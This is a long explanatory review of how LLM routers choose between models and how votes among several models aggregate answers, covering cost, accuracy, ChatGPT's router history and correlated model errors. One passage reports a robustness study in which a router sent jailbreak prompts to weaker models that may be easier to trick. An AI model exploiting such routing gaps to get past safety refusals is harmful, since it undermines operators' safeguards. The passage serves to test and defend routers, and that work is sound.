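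*Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (Lee, August 2026) reported a much larger role for the type of task. Lee tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 98 questions in English, Korean and Hindi, making 294 in total. The questions covered seven types of task, from maths and coding to extracting data from documents. Lee ran everything twice with identical settings, and 5.37% of the marks changed between runs even at temperature 0. To limit the effect of luck, Lee counted an answer as right only if the model got it right both times.

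By that rule, Claude Opus 5 answered 245 questions correctly and the oracle 274, a gap of 29. Giving each type of task its own fixed model recovered 21 of the 29, and seven of the remaining eight were coding problems. Choosing by language as well recovered two more, leaving six.

Lee's gain of 7.1 points is 72% of the gap, which leaves 2.7 points. In the tests by Li and colleagues, choosing the best model for each test would gain 5.1 points for small models and 3.2 for flagship models. That is only 22% and 16% of the gap, leaving 18.5 and 16.5 points. The studies therefore differ less in the points gained than in the points that remain.

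Luck probably explains part of that, because Li and colleagues scored only one answer per model, while Lee's rule removes many lucky guesses.

Lee's 21 is likely too high, though, because Lee used the same questions to choose the model for each type of task and to count its successes. Lee compared 14 models on 42 questions (14 questions, each in three languages), so some of the chosen models will have come first by chance. Each type of task also came from a single source, so the result may reflect the formats of those seven tests as much as the seven kinds of work.

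The cheap lookup table is the more useful finding for an operator, and a trained router should have to beat it. Lee's chosen table, which assigns a model to each combination of task and language, produced 262 correct answers for $3.33, compared with 245 for $7.69 from Claude Opus 5. Those figures also come from the questions Lee used to build the table, but a table like this is easy to check on new ones.

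### Paying for the strongest model anyway

A router that relies on little more than the models' average performance can waste money as well as miss answers. *When Routing Collapses* (February 2026) describes how routers send more questions to the most expensive model as the budget per question grows, even when a cheaper model would do. On RouterBench, several routers eventually sent nearly every question to GPT-4. An oracle that breaks ties in favour of the cheaper model needs GPT-4 for fewer than 20% of the questions.

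These routers use a budget instead of a cost penalty. They discard every model that exceeds the budget and pick the one with the highest estimate among the rest. With a large enough budget, this is the same as setting λ = 0, so in the earlier example the router picks model A for every question like the debt question. But A was right on 17 of the 20 similar questions and B on 16, so both were right on at least 13. On those questions, A cost four times as much as B and was no more accurate.

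The original explanation was that small prediction errors flip the ranking of models whose estimates are close. Lai, Chen and Ye (2026) show in a revised version of *When LLM Routers Overpay* that this isn't enough, because random errors push a router towards the cheap model as often as towards the expensive one. When they added such errors to made-up scores, the expensive model won about 50% of the close calls. When they also gave each model a small bonus in line with its average ability, the expensive model won 79.3% of them on RouterBench. Shuffling the bonuses among the models brought the figure back to about 50%.

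They found the same pattern in real routers by splitting every score into the model's average over all questions and the deviation from that average on the current question. A router trained to predict accuracy favoured the expensive model in 97.6% of the close calls. Using only the averages gave 98.6%, and only the deviations about 50%. Larger neighbourhoods made the problem worse for nearest-neighbour routers, because an average over more questions is closer to an average over all of them. This strongly supports Lu and colleagues' explanation of the plateau with a different kind of experiment.

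Routers can also collapse towards the smallest model. Garg and Sagtani trained routers to choose among their four sizes of Gemma 4, using general instructions for which the smallest model was the right choice 79.3% of the time. All three versions of the router learned to pick the smallest model almost every time, regardless of what information about the question they received. They matched the correct label in 79.3% of cases, the same score as always using the smallest model. On the same kind of instructions, their answer quality was 7.9 points below the oracle's. A router tends to settle on whichever choice is safest under its training, which can just as easily be the cheapest model as the most expensive.

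Lai and colleagues offer a remedy called EquiRouter. It is trained on pairs of models answering the same question, and learns to rank the better one higher, or the cheaper one if they did equally well. On RouterBench, EquiRouter matched the strongest single model at 89.1% of the cost of calling GPT-4 every time, which is 8.6% less than the next best router needed. The February version of the paper reported a 17% saving over the next best router. On three other benchmarks, the saving was 11.2%, 10.8% and 1.3%.

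The rule for ties, the part most directly meant to prevent overpaying, contributes little of this. Without it, the cost rose only from 89.1% to 89.3% on RouterBench and by 1 to 1.5 percentage points on the other benchmarks. Removing the whole ranking objective had a much larger effect, and the router could no longer match the strongest model on three of the four benchmarks.

In the plateau comparison, EquiRouter tied for fourth place on accuracy, 0.16 points behind nearest neighbours. It also had no clear advantage when the score included cost. On Nine-by-30k, its average utility over four values of λ was 26.36 on a scale of 100, against 26.34 for nearest neighbours and 26.45 for Zooter. A cost penalty already steers any router away from an expensive model that is only slightly better, so EquiRouter has less to correct. It is most useful to an operator who wants to match the strongest model's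 accuracy as cheaply as possible, and it then saves about a tenth of the cost.

### Looking at an answer before choosing

Lu and colleagues conclude that routers need more information than the question itself. They suggest letting the candidate models start answering, then routing on the partial outputs, or routing on an estimate of confidence from a first attempt. A model may run into trouble that the question's wording didn't reveal. They propose this for future research and don't test it.

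Cascades offer a rough test of a related idea, since they use one model's complete answer to decide whether to call another. Li and colleagues ran FrugalGPT with Qwen3-235B as the cheap model and GPT-5 as the expensive one. It scored 59.71%, about 6 points below GPT-5, for 47% of GPT-5's cost. This was no better than random routing, because sending a random 44% of the questions to GPT-5 and the rest to Qwen3-235B would have cost the same and scored about 60.2%. The cascade did poorly partly because each rejected answer meant paying for both models, and partly because its scoring model didn't choose which answers to reject well enough to make up for the extra cost. Another scoring model or threshold might do better.

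*Router-R1* reads each reply before it decides whether to call another model. It made significantly more calls on questions that require several linked facts than on simpler ones, which suggests that it adjusts its effort to the task. But it also combines the replies into an answer, so its results don't isolate how much reading the replies improves routing.

Partial outputs would cost less than complete ones, but there would still be a charge for every model to read the whole question. At the prices used earlier for the debt question, starting three models and stopping two of them after 100 tokens would cost about $0.10, compared with $0.06 for a router and $0.17 for letting all three finish. The extra $0.04 over the router is worth spending only if the opening of an answer shows whether the rest will be right, and it may not, because an agent that is about to overlook the footnote may begin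 its answer the same way as one that will notice it.

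## How have routers behaved in commercial use?

The best-known commercial router ran inside ChatGPT. OpenAI launched it with GPT-5 in August 2025, and by September 2026 had withdrawn it from every plan for individuals, except for switching models for safety reasons. Microsoft and Cloudflare have been building routers for software developers.

### GPT-5 and the retreat from routing

GPT-5 was a group of models, as Goldman (2025) explains in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, though many users thought it was a single model. For each request, a router chose between models that answered quickly and reasoning models, which spend extra computing time on a problem before they answer. The router replaced a menu of models that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called a "very confusing mess".

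Users soon posted examples of GPT-5 making simple mistakes in maths and geography. Altman said on 8 August, in a post reproduced by Willison (2025), that the router had broken the day before for "a chunk of the day", which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". According to Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy*, some queries hadn't reached the reasoning model. Altman promised to adjust when the router switched to reasoning, make it clearer which model was answering, and make it easier for users to turn on reasoning manually.

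The fault explains only some of the complaints. Goldman reports that people also missed older models they had grown attached to, and resented losing control over which model they used. Jiaxuan You, who studies routing at the University of Illinois, suspected but couldn't confirm that the router sent parts of one query to different models, which then gave contradictory answers.

The router got more people to use reasoning models, which few had been choosing for themselves. Altman said that use of these models rose from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among subscribers to the $20 Plus plan.

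OpenAI removed automatic switching for free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan, according to a release note of 11 December 2025 quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. A source told WIRED, which broke the story, that the router had reduced the number of daily users because reasoning models can take minutes to answer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. Reasoning also costs OpenAI more. The company told WIRED that free and Go users preferred the ordinary chat experience. A router can pick the more accurate model and still drive people away. The usual routing score subtracts a penalty for price but doesn't account for how long users wait.

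Paying users kept the router longer. In March 2026 OpenAI moved it into a settings menu, according to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). In August the company gave Plus and Pro subscribers a single model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for both quick and slow answers, with a slider for how long it thinks. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) presents this as a way to keep the tone consistent, so that asking for more thought no longer feels like switching models. On 14 September OpenAI retired automatic switching for these plans too.

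By early December 2026, most people had to choose for themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a help page, describes the current arrangement:

| Plan | Who decides how much ChatGPT thinks |
|---|---|
| Free and Go | The user, with a Think button; the model is always GPT-5.6 Luna |
| Plus and Pro | The user, by choosing a model and a thinking level |
| Business | The user, or ChatGPT if an automatic setting is on |

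OpenAI noted in an October version of the page that typing "think harder" doesn't change the thinking level on Plus and Pro. ChatGPT still changes models when a subscriber runs out of allowance. On the $200 Pro plan, for instance, it switches from GPT-6 Pro to GPT-5.6 at a medium thinking level. Because that switch depends on how much the subscriber has used, a hard question asked late in the week can get the weaker model.

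The new arrangement makes the choice visible, but users now have to decide when a question needs reasoning. Someone asking about a company's debt, for example, has to suspect that the answer may depend on a footnote and press Think. Few free users asked for reasoning before the router was introduced.

### Routers for developers

Microsoft's router works with more than 40 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Meta. A developer sends it every request instead of naming a model. According to Microsoft's *Model router in Foundry Models* (November 2026), the router first discards models that can't handle the request, for example because the request includes an image. It then reads the request and the conversation so far, estimates how well each remaining model would answer, and picks one. The developer can set it to favour quality, cost or a balance of the two. This setting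 works much like λ in the formula given earlier.

A preview feature also makes the router account for the cost of switching models mid-conversation. Providers temporarily cache text a model has already processed, so continuing with the same model is cheaper and faster. A new model has to process the whole conversation from the start. At the earlier price of $8 per million input tokens, this would cost $0.40 for a 50,000-token conversation. The router may therefore stay with the current model if its estimated quality is close to that of the alternatives.

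Each response includes the name of the model that wrote it. Developers therefore get roughly what Altman promised ChatGPT's users, but they decide whether their own users see the name.

Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects web traffic, released its Auto Router for public testing in October 2026. According to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026), a classifier scores each request on complexity, ambiguity, stakes and how much it depends on context. In Cloudflare's own test, the router had a success rate ten percentage points lower than Claude Opus 5.5's and cost a third as much.

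InfoQ also reports doubts about how reliable the score for stakes is in a long agent session. An agent that is moving a company's payment records to a new database may make dozens of requests, and most of them, such as "list the columns in this table", look harmless on their own. If the classifier judges each request by its wording, it may send a step that the whole job depends on to a cheap model.

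### Ten points for two thirds of the price

The value of Cloudflare's trade-off depends on how much harm a failure does and who bears it. Suppose Opus 5.5 attempts 100 tasks at $1 each and completes 80, while the router attempts them at $0.33 each and completes 70. The router saves $67 but fails ten more tasks, so each extra success from Opus costs $6.70. That is excellent value when checking a contract but poor value when drafting a social media post.

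In this example, the operator keeps the $67 unless it lowers its prices, while users face ten more failures, 30 instead of 20. A user who knows about the router can ask for the stronger model when a task matters. A user who doesn't may conclude that AI can't do the task, or trust a weaker model's answer because of the stronger model's reputation. Trying again may not help, since the same request is likely to go to the same model.

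Users would also struggle to detect the trade-off. Someone would need to check about 290 answers from each system to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 70% with a standard statistical test. ChatGPT's users noticed a problem within a day, but there were hundreds of millions of them, and they could share their experiences.

A router maker's own test results may not apply to another operator's requests. LiteLLM, which makes software for connecting applications to many models, tested its router against Claude Opus 5. On 220 prompts from six public benchmarks, the router kept 97.1% of Opus 5's quality and cost 40.4% less. On the 8,399 queries of RouterArena, it kept 87.3% and cost 74.5% less. The first test is too small to support a precise claim, because the router's pass rate of 91.8% and Opus 5's 94.5% differ by only six prompts.

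### Hard questions, dangerous questions

An average can also hide a router that treats whole categories of request badly. Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2026), in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, tested three routers trained on human preferences and two commercial ones. The tests used simple requests in categories such as coding, translation, maths and general knowledge, and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety rules. The routers often chose a model by the category of the request. One, built on the small text encoder BERT, sent every coding and maths request to the strongest model, even when a simpler model would have been good enough. It sent jailbreak attempts to weaker models.

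Routing by category can work. Lee's lookup table did this and beat the best fixed model at less than half the cost. The BERT router wastes money on easy coding and maths requests, but its handling of jailbreaks is more serious because a weaker model may be easier to trick. Training a router on which answers people prefer does not obviously teach it which model is best at refusing. An operator could thoroughly test its strongest model against jailbreaks, then find that most attacks reach a different model.

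Some companies route by risk instead of difficulty. ChatGPT's router used to send messages that showed signs of psychological distress to models designed to handle them. The Decoder reports that free users lost this, along with the rest of the router, in December 2025. OpenAI justified the change by saying that GPT-5.2 Instant, the new default, scored better on safety benchmarks. On Plus and Pro, ChatGPT can still switch models automatically for safety.

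Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Fable 5, which it launched in June 2026, sent some requests to a weaker model. This is the safer choice when the concern is that a very capable model could give real help with a cyberattack. It was a mistake for the BERT router because the danger there was that a model would give in to a jailbreak, and those requests should go to whichever model resists best, which may well be the strongest.

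Routers that sort requests by risk also make mistakes, mostly on harmless requests because there are so many more of them. If 100 of every 100,000 requests are dangerous, a classifier that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 95 dangerous requests and 999 harmless ones. More than nine in ten of the requests it sends to the weaker model will be harmless, and the people who made them will just see a worse answer unless the product tells them about the switch.

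### Checking a router before relying on it

The accuracy of a whole system is a poor measure of its router. Suppose a router splits questions evenly and at random between a small model that is right 60% of the time and a large one that is right 90% of the time. The system's accuracy is 75%. Replacing the large model with one that is right 98% of the time raises that to 79%, though the router still chooses at random.

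Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair and Comprehensive Evaluation of Routers in Collaborative LLM Systems*, therefore propose using AUROC to measure separately how well a router predicts whether the small model will answer correctly. They also recommend testing routers on kinds of question they weren't trained on. A router that used a text encoder scored 0.59 on the kinds it had trained on and 0.55 on others, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. The team's own router, which uses the small model's internal activity as it processes the question, scored 0.69 and 0.65.

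This measure gives a router credit for sending the large model any question the small one would get wrong, including questions the large model would also get wrong. For those questions, the operator pays more and still gets a wrong answer.

Wu and colleagues also want the test to match the operator's needs. A customer-support service might ask how accurate the system is when the large model can take only a small share of requests. A hospital might ask how many requests must go to the large model to keep nearly all of that model's accuracy. One router can be better than another for the first purpose and worse for the second, and a score averaged over every setting hides the difference.

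Even with the right measure, passing one test is weak evidence that a router will do well on new requests. *When the Cheapest Feasible Router Fails* (Hu, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) examined routers that can decline to answer. Each had to stay below a maximum error rate on the requests it answered and answer a minimum share of all requests. The researchers used 20% of the RouterBench data to build a range of routers, another 20% to audit them and the remaining 60% as new requests. They repeated this with 20 random splits and six pairs of targets. In the table, a failure means that an approved router missed a target on the new requests.

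| Rule for approving a router | Cases with an approved router | Approved routers that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest one that passes the audit | 91.82% | 32.22% |
| Cheapest on one sample, then audited on another | 63.00% | 21.08% |
| Passes with 5 points to spare | 87.72% | 7.25% |
| Passes with 10 points to spare | 86.32% | 1.78% |
| Passes with 15 points to spare | 82.74% | 0.38% |
| MARC-P, the study's own method | 85.79% | 0.73% |

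Choosing the cheapest router that passes an audit is risky because cheap routers tend to perform close to the limits, where passing depends on luck. Suppose the limit is 30% errors and a router's true error rate is 32%. On an audit of 200 questions, it has about a 30% chance of passing. If an operator audits five such routers and the results are independent, there is an 83% chance that at least one passes, and the operator may then choose it because it is cheap. When approved routers failed, they missed a target by 3.15 percentage points on average. Most of the failures involved answering too few requests, which an operator who tracks only answer accuracy would overlook.

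MARC-P estimates the uncertainty in each router's audit results and requires even the pessimistic end of the range to clear both targets by five points. Among the qualifying routers that cost at most 25% more than the cheapest of them, it picks the one with the largest margin. Its choices cost about 2.4 times as much per request as simply picking the cheapest router that passed the audit, although the two rules didn't approve routers in exactly the same cases. Some of the apparent saving from the cheapest router therefore came from choosing one that couldn't reliably meet the targets. Requiring a fixed ten-point margin did nearly as well as MARC-P at a similar cost, and is much easier to apply.

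With a five-point margin, expanding the audit from 10% to 40% of the data also cut the share of cases that ended in a failed deployment from 10.73% to 3.16%.

Hu and colleagues found the same problem in nearest-neighbour routers choosing among 11 models. The cheapest router that passed went on to fail in 334 of 983 deployments, compared with 31 of 828 for routers approved by MARC-P. MARC-P never approved a router on two of the ten tests, the very hard exam HLE and the programming test SWE-bench. An operator whose requests resemble those two tests would do better to use a fixed model until it has stronger evidence for a router.

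These failures occurred in favourable conditions. The new requests came from the same tests as the audit questions, the models stayed the same, and no real users were involved. In a live product, both the requests and the models change. Microsoft added 18 models to its router between August and November 2026, and any of them could alter which model answers a question. An operator can limit the router to models it has tested, record which model wrote each answer, and repeat the audit whenever the pool changes. It should also find out what happens when the router breaks. When ChatGPT's router failed in August 2025, some hard questions were left with a model that wasn't suited to them.

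Choosing a fixed model doesn't remove the need for these checks. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the thinking time for two settings of GPT-5.2 Thinking and accidentally shortened it for a third, Extended, which people select when they want more careful answers. The label in the menu stayed the same, and OpenAI didn't restore the original setting until 4 February.

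## When does a vote among agents pick the right answer?

Voting, unlike routing, doesn't require predicting which agent will be right. Under majority voting, an answer wins only if more than half of the agents give it. Under plurality voting, the most common answer wins, even without a majority. If five agents split 2–1–1–1 among four answers, the answer with two votes wins under plurality voting, but no answer wins under majority voting.

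Once more than half the agents agree on an answer, later votes can't change the result, so the coordinator can stop asking. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026) did this in *EMS* with nine models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, and called 32% fewer agents on average. This takes longer than asking all the agents at once, because some start only after others have finished.

### Condorcet's theorem

The mathematical case for voting dates from 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet published what is now called the jury theorem. It applies when an odd number of voters choose between two answers. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the main conditions: all voters are equally accurate, each is right more than half the time, and they vote independently, which means they don't influence one another or share an outside influence. Under these conditions, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the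 group grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%.

With three agents at 70%, all three are right 34.3% of the time (0.7³) and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time (3 × 0.7² × 0.3). The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. For agents below 50%, voting makes things worse:

| Agents voting | Each right 70% of the time | Each right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 35.2% |
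| 5 | 83.7% | 31.7% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 26.7% |

The margin of a vote also indicates how reliable the result is. When three agents that are each right 70% of the time agree unanimously, they are right 92.7% of the time, but a 2–1 majority is right only 70% of the time, no better than one agent alone. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives the example of 14 advisers with the same 70% accuracy. Their majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is 8–6. Two agents that agree are as reliable as that 8–6 majority, because under these conditions only the margin matters. A coordinator could treat a narrow win as a reason to consult another model.

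With more than two options, voting can improve accuracy even when each agent is usually wrong, as long as the wrong answers are spread across different options. If three agents are each right 40% of the time on a four-option question, and each wrong option attracts 20% of their answers, a plurality vote with random tie-breaks is right 44.8% of the time. But if every mistaken agent picks the same wrong option, the question effectively has two options, and the vote is right 35.2% of the time.

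### One strong agent and two weak ones

If one agent is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 79.2% of the time, almost 11 points below the strong agent alone. That total includes the cases where the strong agent and at least one weak agent are right (75.6%) and the cases where only the two weak agents are right (3.6%). Weaker agents can still help if their accuracy is close enough to the strongest agent's. With one agent at 80% and two at 70%, the majority is right 82.6% of the time.

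Giving better agents more weight makes a vote more reliable. Suppose a strong agent is right 90% of the time, two weak agents are each right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The strong agent answers "yes", both weak agents answer "no", and the two answers were equally likely beforehand. The chance of this split is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if "yes" is right and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if "no" is right. "Yes" is therefore four times as likely to be right as "no", even though it lost the vote.

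In general, an agent with accuracy *p* multiplies the odds in favour of its answer by *p*/(1 − *p*). That factor is 9 for the strong agent and 1.5 for each weak one, or 2.25 for the two together. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the coordinator can give each vote the weight

log(*p*/(1 − *p*))

and pick the answer with the highest total. With natural logarithms, the strong agent's vote counts 2.20 and the two weak votes count 0.81 together. The weighted vote always follows the strong agent and scores 90%. The weak agents no longer do any harm, but they add nothing either. It would take six of them, all in agreement, to overrule the strong agent. An agent at 50% gets no weight, and one at 40% gets a negative weight, so its vote counts for the opposite answer.

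Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond Majority Voting* that when the agents' errors are independent, no rule using the same information can do better than the weighted vote. For *K* options, the weight of an agent with accuracy *p* becomes log((*K* − 1)*p*/(1 − *p*)), assuming wrong answers spread evenly over the wrong options. The weighted vote then beats each agent alone unless one agent's weight is at least as large as all the others' combined.

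The accuracies usually come from test questions with known answers, and a short test can give badly wrong weights. An agent that gets all 20 questions right would receive infinite weight. A common fix is to add one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong one, which lowers the weight to 3.04. In the example above, the two weak agents' combined weight would equal the strong agent's if the coordinator rated each of them at 75%. An agent with a true accuracy of 60% scores at least that high, 15 out of 20, about one time in eight.

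Without using an answer key, Liu and colleagues rate each agent by how often it agreed with the outcome of past votes. Agreeing with a wrong majority therefore raises an agent's rating. But their system uses the ratings only to decide which agents to ask first, so an inaccurate rating adds calls without changing the answer.

Even a perfectly measured average can give an agent's vote the wrong weight if the agent's accuracy varies by question. The 90% agent might be right only half the time when a footnote matters, as in the debt question. Its vote should then get no weight, but its average still gives it 2.20, enough to overrule two agents that would do better. Separate weights for each type of question would help, but each would be estimated from fewer test questions. Some coordinators instead weight votes by the confidence each agent states, which works only if that confidence is reliable.

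### When agents make the same mistakes

Independence is the condition that language models violate most clearly. Suppose three agents each have a 70% chance of answering any question correctly. On half the questions they are all right or all wrong together, and on the rest they answer independently. The majority scores 70% on the first half and 78.4% on the second, or 74.2% overall, so voting gains half as much as it would if the agents always answered independently.

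Agents can be wrong on the same questions without copying each other. Suppose three agents answer every question independently, but each is right 95% of the time on the easy half and 45% of the time on the hard half, for an average of 70%. A majority vote is right on 99.3% of the easy questions and 42.5% of the hard ones, for an average of 70.9%. Adding more agents would lower that average, because a larger vote is more likely to be wrong on the hard half. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, in general, the error rate of a very large vote approaches the share of cases in which each agent is more likely to be wrong than right.

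The table compares these examples. The error correlation is 0 if one agent's mistakes don't help predict another's, and 1 if the agents always fail together.

| How the 70% agents err | Error correlation | Vote of three | Very large vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0 | 78.4% | 100% |
| Together on half the questions | 0.50 | 74.2% | 85% |
| Mostly on hard questions | 0.30 | 70.9% | 50% |

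Researchers often convert the average correlation between agents' errors, *ρ*, into an effective number of independent voters, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the number of agents. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand agents are equivalent to about ten independent ones.

This number describes how much the vote share varies, and it can be a poor guide to accuracy. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses it in a formula that estimates how often a majority is right. For the very large votes in the table, the formula would give 73% for agents that fail together on half the questions, when the true figure is 85%, and 79% for agents that fail mostly on hard questions, when the true figure is 50%. A low correlation alone therefore does not show that a vote is reliable.

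### How often models err together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On Stanford's HELM, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random picks.

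Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more in their errors, even after accounting for which company made each model. Their estimates imply that two HELM models, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, give the same wrong answer 13.5 percentage points more often than two average models. The difference is 5 points on Hugging Face. Having the same developer added 2.2 points on HELM and 6.6 on Hugging Face.

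Assuming that models pick wrong answers at random underestimates how often they would agree by chance, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this by checking how often other models' wrong answers to the same questions matched. They still found that pairs among 38 models, including GPT-5.6 and Grok, failed together more often than chance on ten tests. They also compressed the models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts to measure how similar their character patterns were. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, shared failure was 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar patterns and 0.086 for those with the least similar. Similarity in meaning made almost no difference. An operator could use this method to look for varied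 models without an answer key, but Tieman and Markou didn't test whether models chosen this way vote more accurately.

Language models' errors are also correlated when they make numerical estimates. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports an error correlation of 0.591 among different small models making rough estimates of unknown quantities. At that level, 30 estimates are equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones.

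*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how shared errors affect a vote. Nine models from seven companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, answered 1,000 questions from each of three tests about how sentences relate. The most common answer among 100 people counted as right.

| Test | Best single model | Vote of nine | Prediction for independent models |
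|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |

On MNLI, the nine models counted as 2.18 independent voters. They were unanimous on 319 questions and wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Some MNLI sentences are ambiguous, so an "error" may be a reasonable minority reading. But even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the models counted as only 2.67 independent voters. Using only the best model from each company lowered the number to 1.93, because the best models tended to fail on the same questions.

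Weak voters can lower a vote's accuracy, as can shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. A vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, almost ten points above the average model but below Gemini 3.1 Pro's 90.5%. They attribute the shortfall to correlated errors, since models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. But the pool also included models that scored below 60%, which probably lowered the vote's score too. A vote among only the four strongest models would help separate the two causes.

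### Do the strongest models share the most mistakes?

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models on choosing the better of two answers. On 400 pairs from RewardBench, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.56. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Five small open models were right 66% of the time on average, with an error correlation of only 0.20.

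On RewardBench, a majority vote of the three strong models was 93.3% accurate, about one point above their average. On 300 pairs from a safety test, it was 68% accurate, three points below their average. Adding eight other models made the voters' errors more independent, which raised the effective number of voters on both tests. Accuracy fell to 91.5% on RewardBench but rose to 71.3% on the safety test, where the strong models had less of a lead over the others.

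Wrong labels may account for some of the strong models' correlation. Suppose three judges were really right 97% of the time, with independent errors, but 5% of the labels were wrong. All three would appear to fail on most of the mislabelled pairs. Their measured accuracy would be 92% and their error correlation 0.59, close to the RewardBench results. When Hossain and colleagues reversed up to 10% of the labels for ten weaker judges, the correlation rose only from 0.208 to 0.226. But weak judges make so many real mistakes that bad labels have little effect on the total.

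When models agree on an answer marked wrong, the answer key may be at fault. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), at least 36 of 37 models chose the same supposedly wrong answer on each of seven MMLU-Pro questions. In six of the seven, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was right. Label errors can't explain every case, though. The study of rough estimates flagged 5.5% of its questions as possible label errors, and removing them changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%.

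### Rescuing a right minority

For 98.4% of the Colombian law questions, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer. Manrique and colleagues conclude that no rule can recover those answers without outside supervision, but they report results only for a majority vote. Other researchers have tried to use the pattern of agreement among models to choose an answer.

One approach is to work out accuracies from agreement, without an answer key. For two agents with accuracies *a* and *b* that make independent errors on two-way questions, the agreement rate *g* satisfies

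(2*a* − 1)(2*b* − 1) = 2*g* − 1

The agents with accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60% would agree 58% of the time in each strong–weak pair and 52% of the time in the weak pair. If every agent beats guessing, solving the three equations recovers those accuracies. But if the weak agents share most of their mistakes and agree 90% of the time, the same equations give an accuracy of 59% for the strong agent and 95% for each weak one, so the weights would favour the weak agents.

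Another rule, called "surprisingly popular", picks the answer that gets more votes than the agents predicted. Suppose the votes on the debt question are "no", "no" and "yes". The two agents that overlooked the footnote expect 95% of agents to say "no", while the one that noticed it expects 70% to overlook it and say "no". On average, the agents expect 87% to say "no", but only 67% do, so the rule picks "yes".

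This can correct the mistakes of human crowds, but Ai and colleagues found that it did worse than a majority vote in their simulations of language models. They proposed an inverse rule that uses predictions calculated from the models' past answers. On questions with two possible answers, the inverse rule in effect adds an answer's predicted popularity to its votes instead of subtracting it. It therefore favours models that usually agree with the others, and would not make the lone "yes" win.

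Tests of both the inverse rule and log-odds weights estimated from agreement used GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4. The task in UltraFeedback is to choose the better of two answers, and the task in ARMMAN is to predict which mothers will drop out of a health information programme.

| Test | Majority | Inverse rule | Estimated weights | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 72.21% | 73.26% | 73.66% | 73.14% |
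| MMLU | 89.32% | 90.01% | 90.37% | 91.02% |
| ARMMAN | 85.24% | 85.78% | 85.78% | 85.32% |

The estimated weights raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.5 points over a majority vote. With four models of similar accuracy, a single vote rarely outweighs two that agree, so the weights probably helped mainly by breaking ties. On MMLU questions where at least two models chose the same wrong option, the weights raised accuracy from 17.2% to 24.8%.

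A coordinator with labelled examples can learn which agreements to trust. If agents B and C have agreed against A on 50 questions with two possible answers and were right on only 20, the coordinator should choose A's answer the next time this happens. *DarkForest* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses such a record, along with each agent's accuracy and a discount for correlated agents. It reports results up to 30.7% better than the strongest rival, but a language model also reviews the candidate answers, so the gain can't be credited to the voting rule alone. Larger pools also leave fewer examples for each group of agreeing agents. Nine agents can form 511 groups, many of which will seldom agree.

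Other attempts to improve the vote have gained little. Kohli tried weighting models by accuracy and estimating which answers each model tends to confuse. Across four tests, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the vote's actual accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent models. Weights based on error correlations closed 21% of the gap on one test but did worse than a plain majority vote on another.

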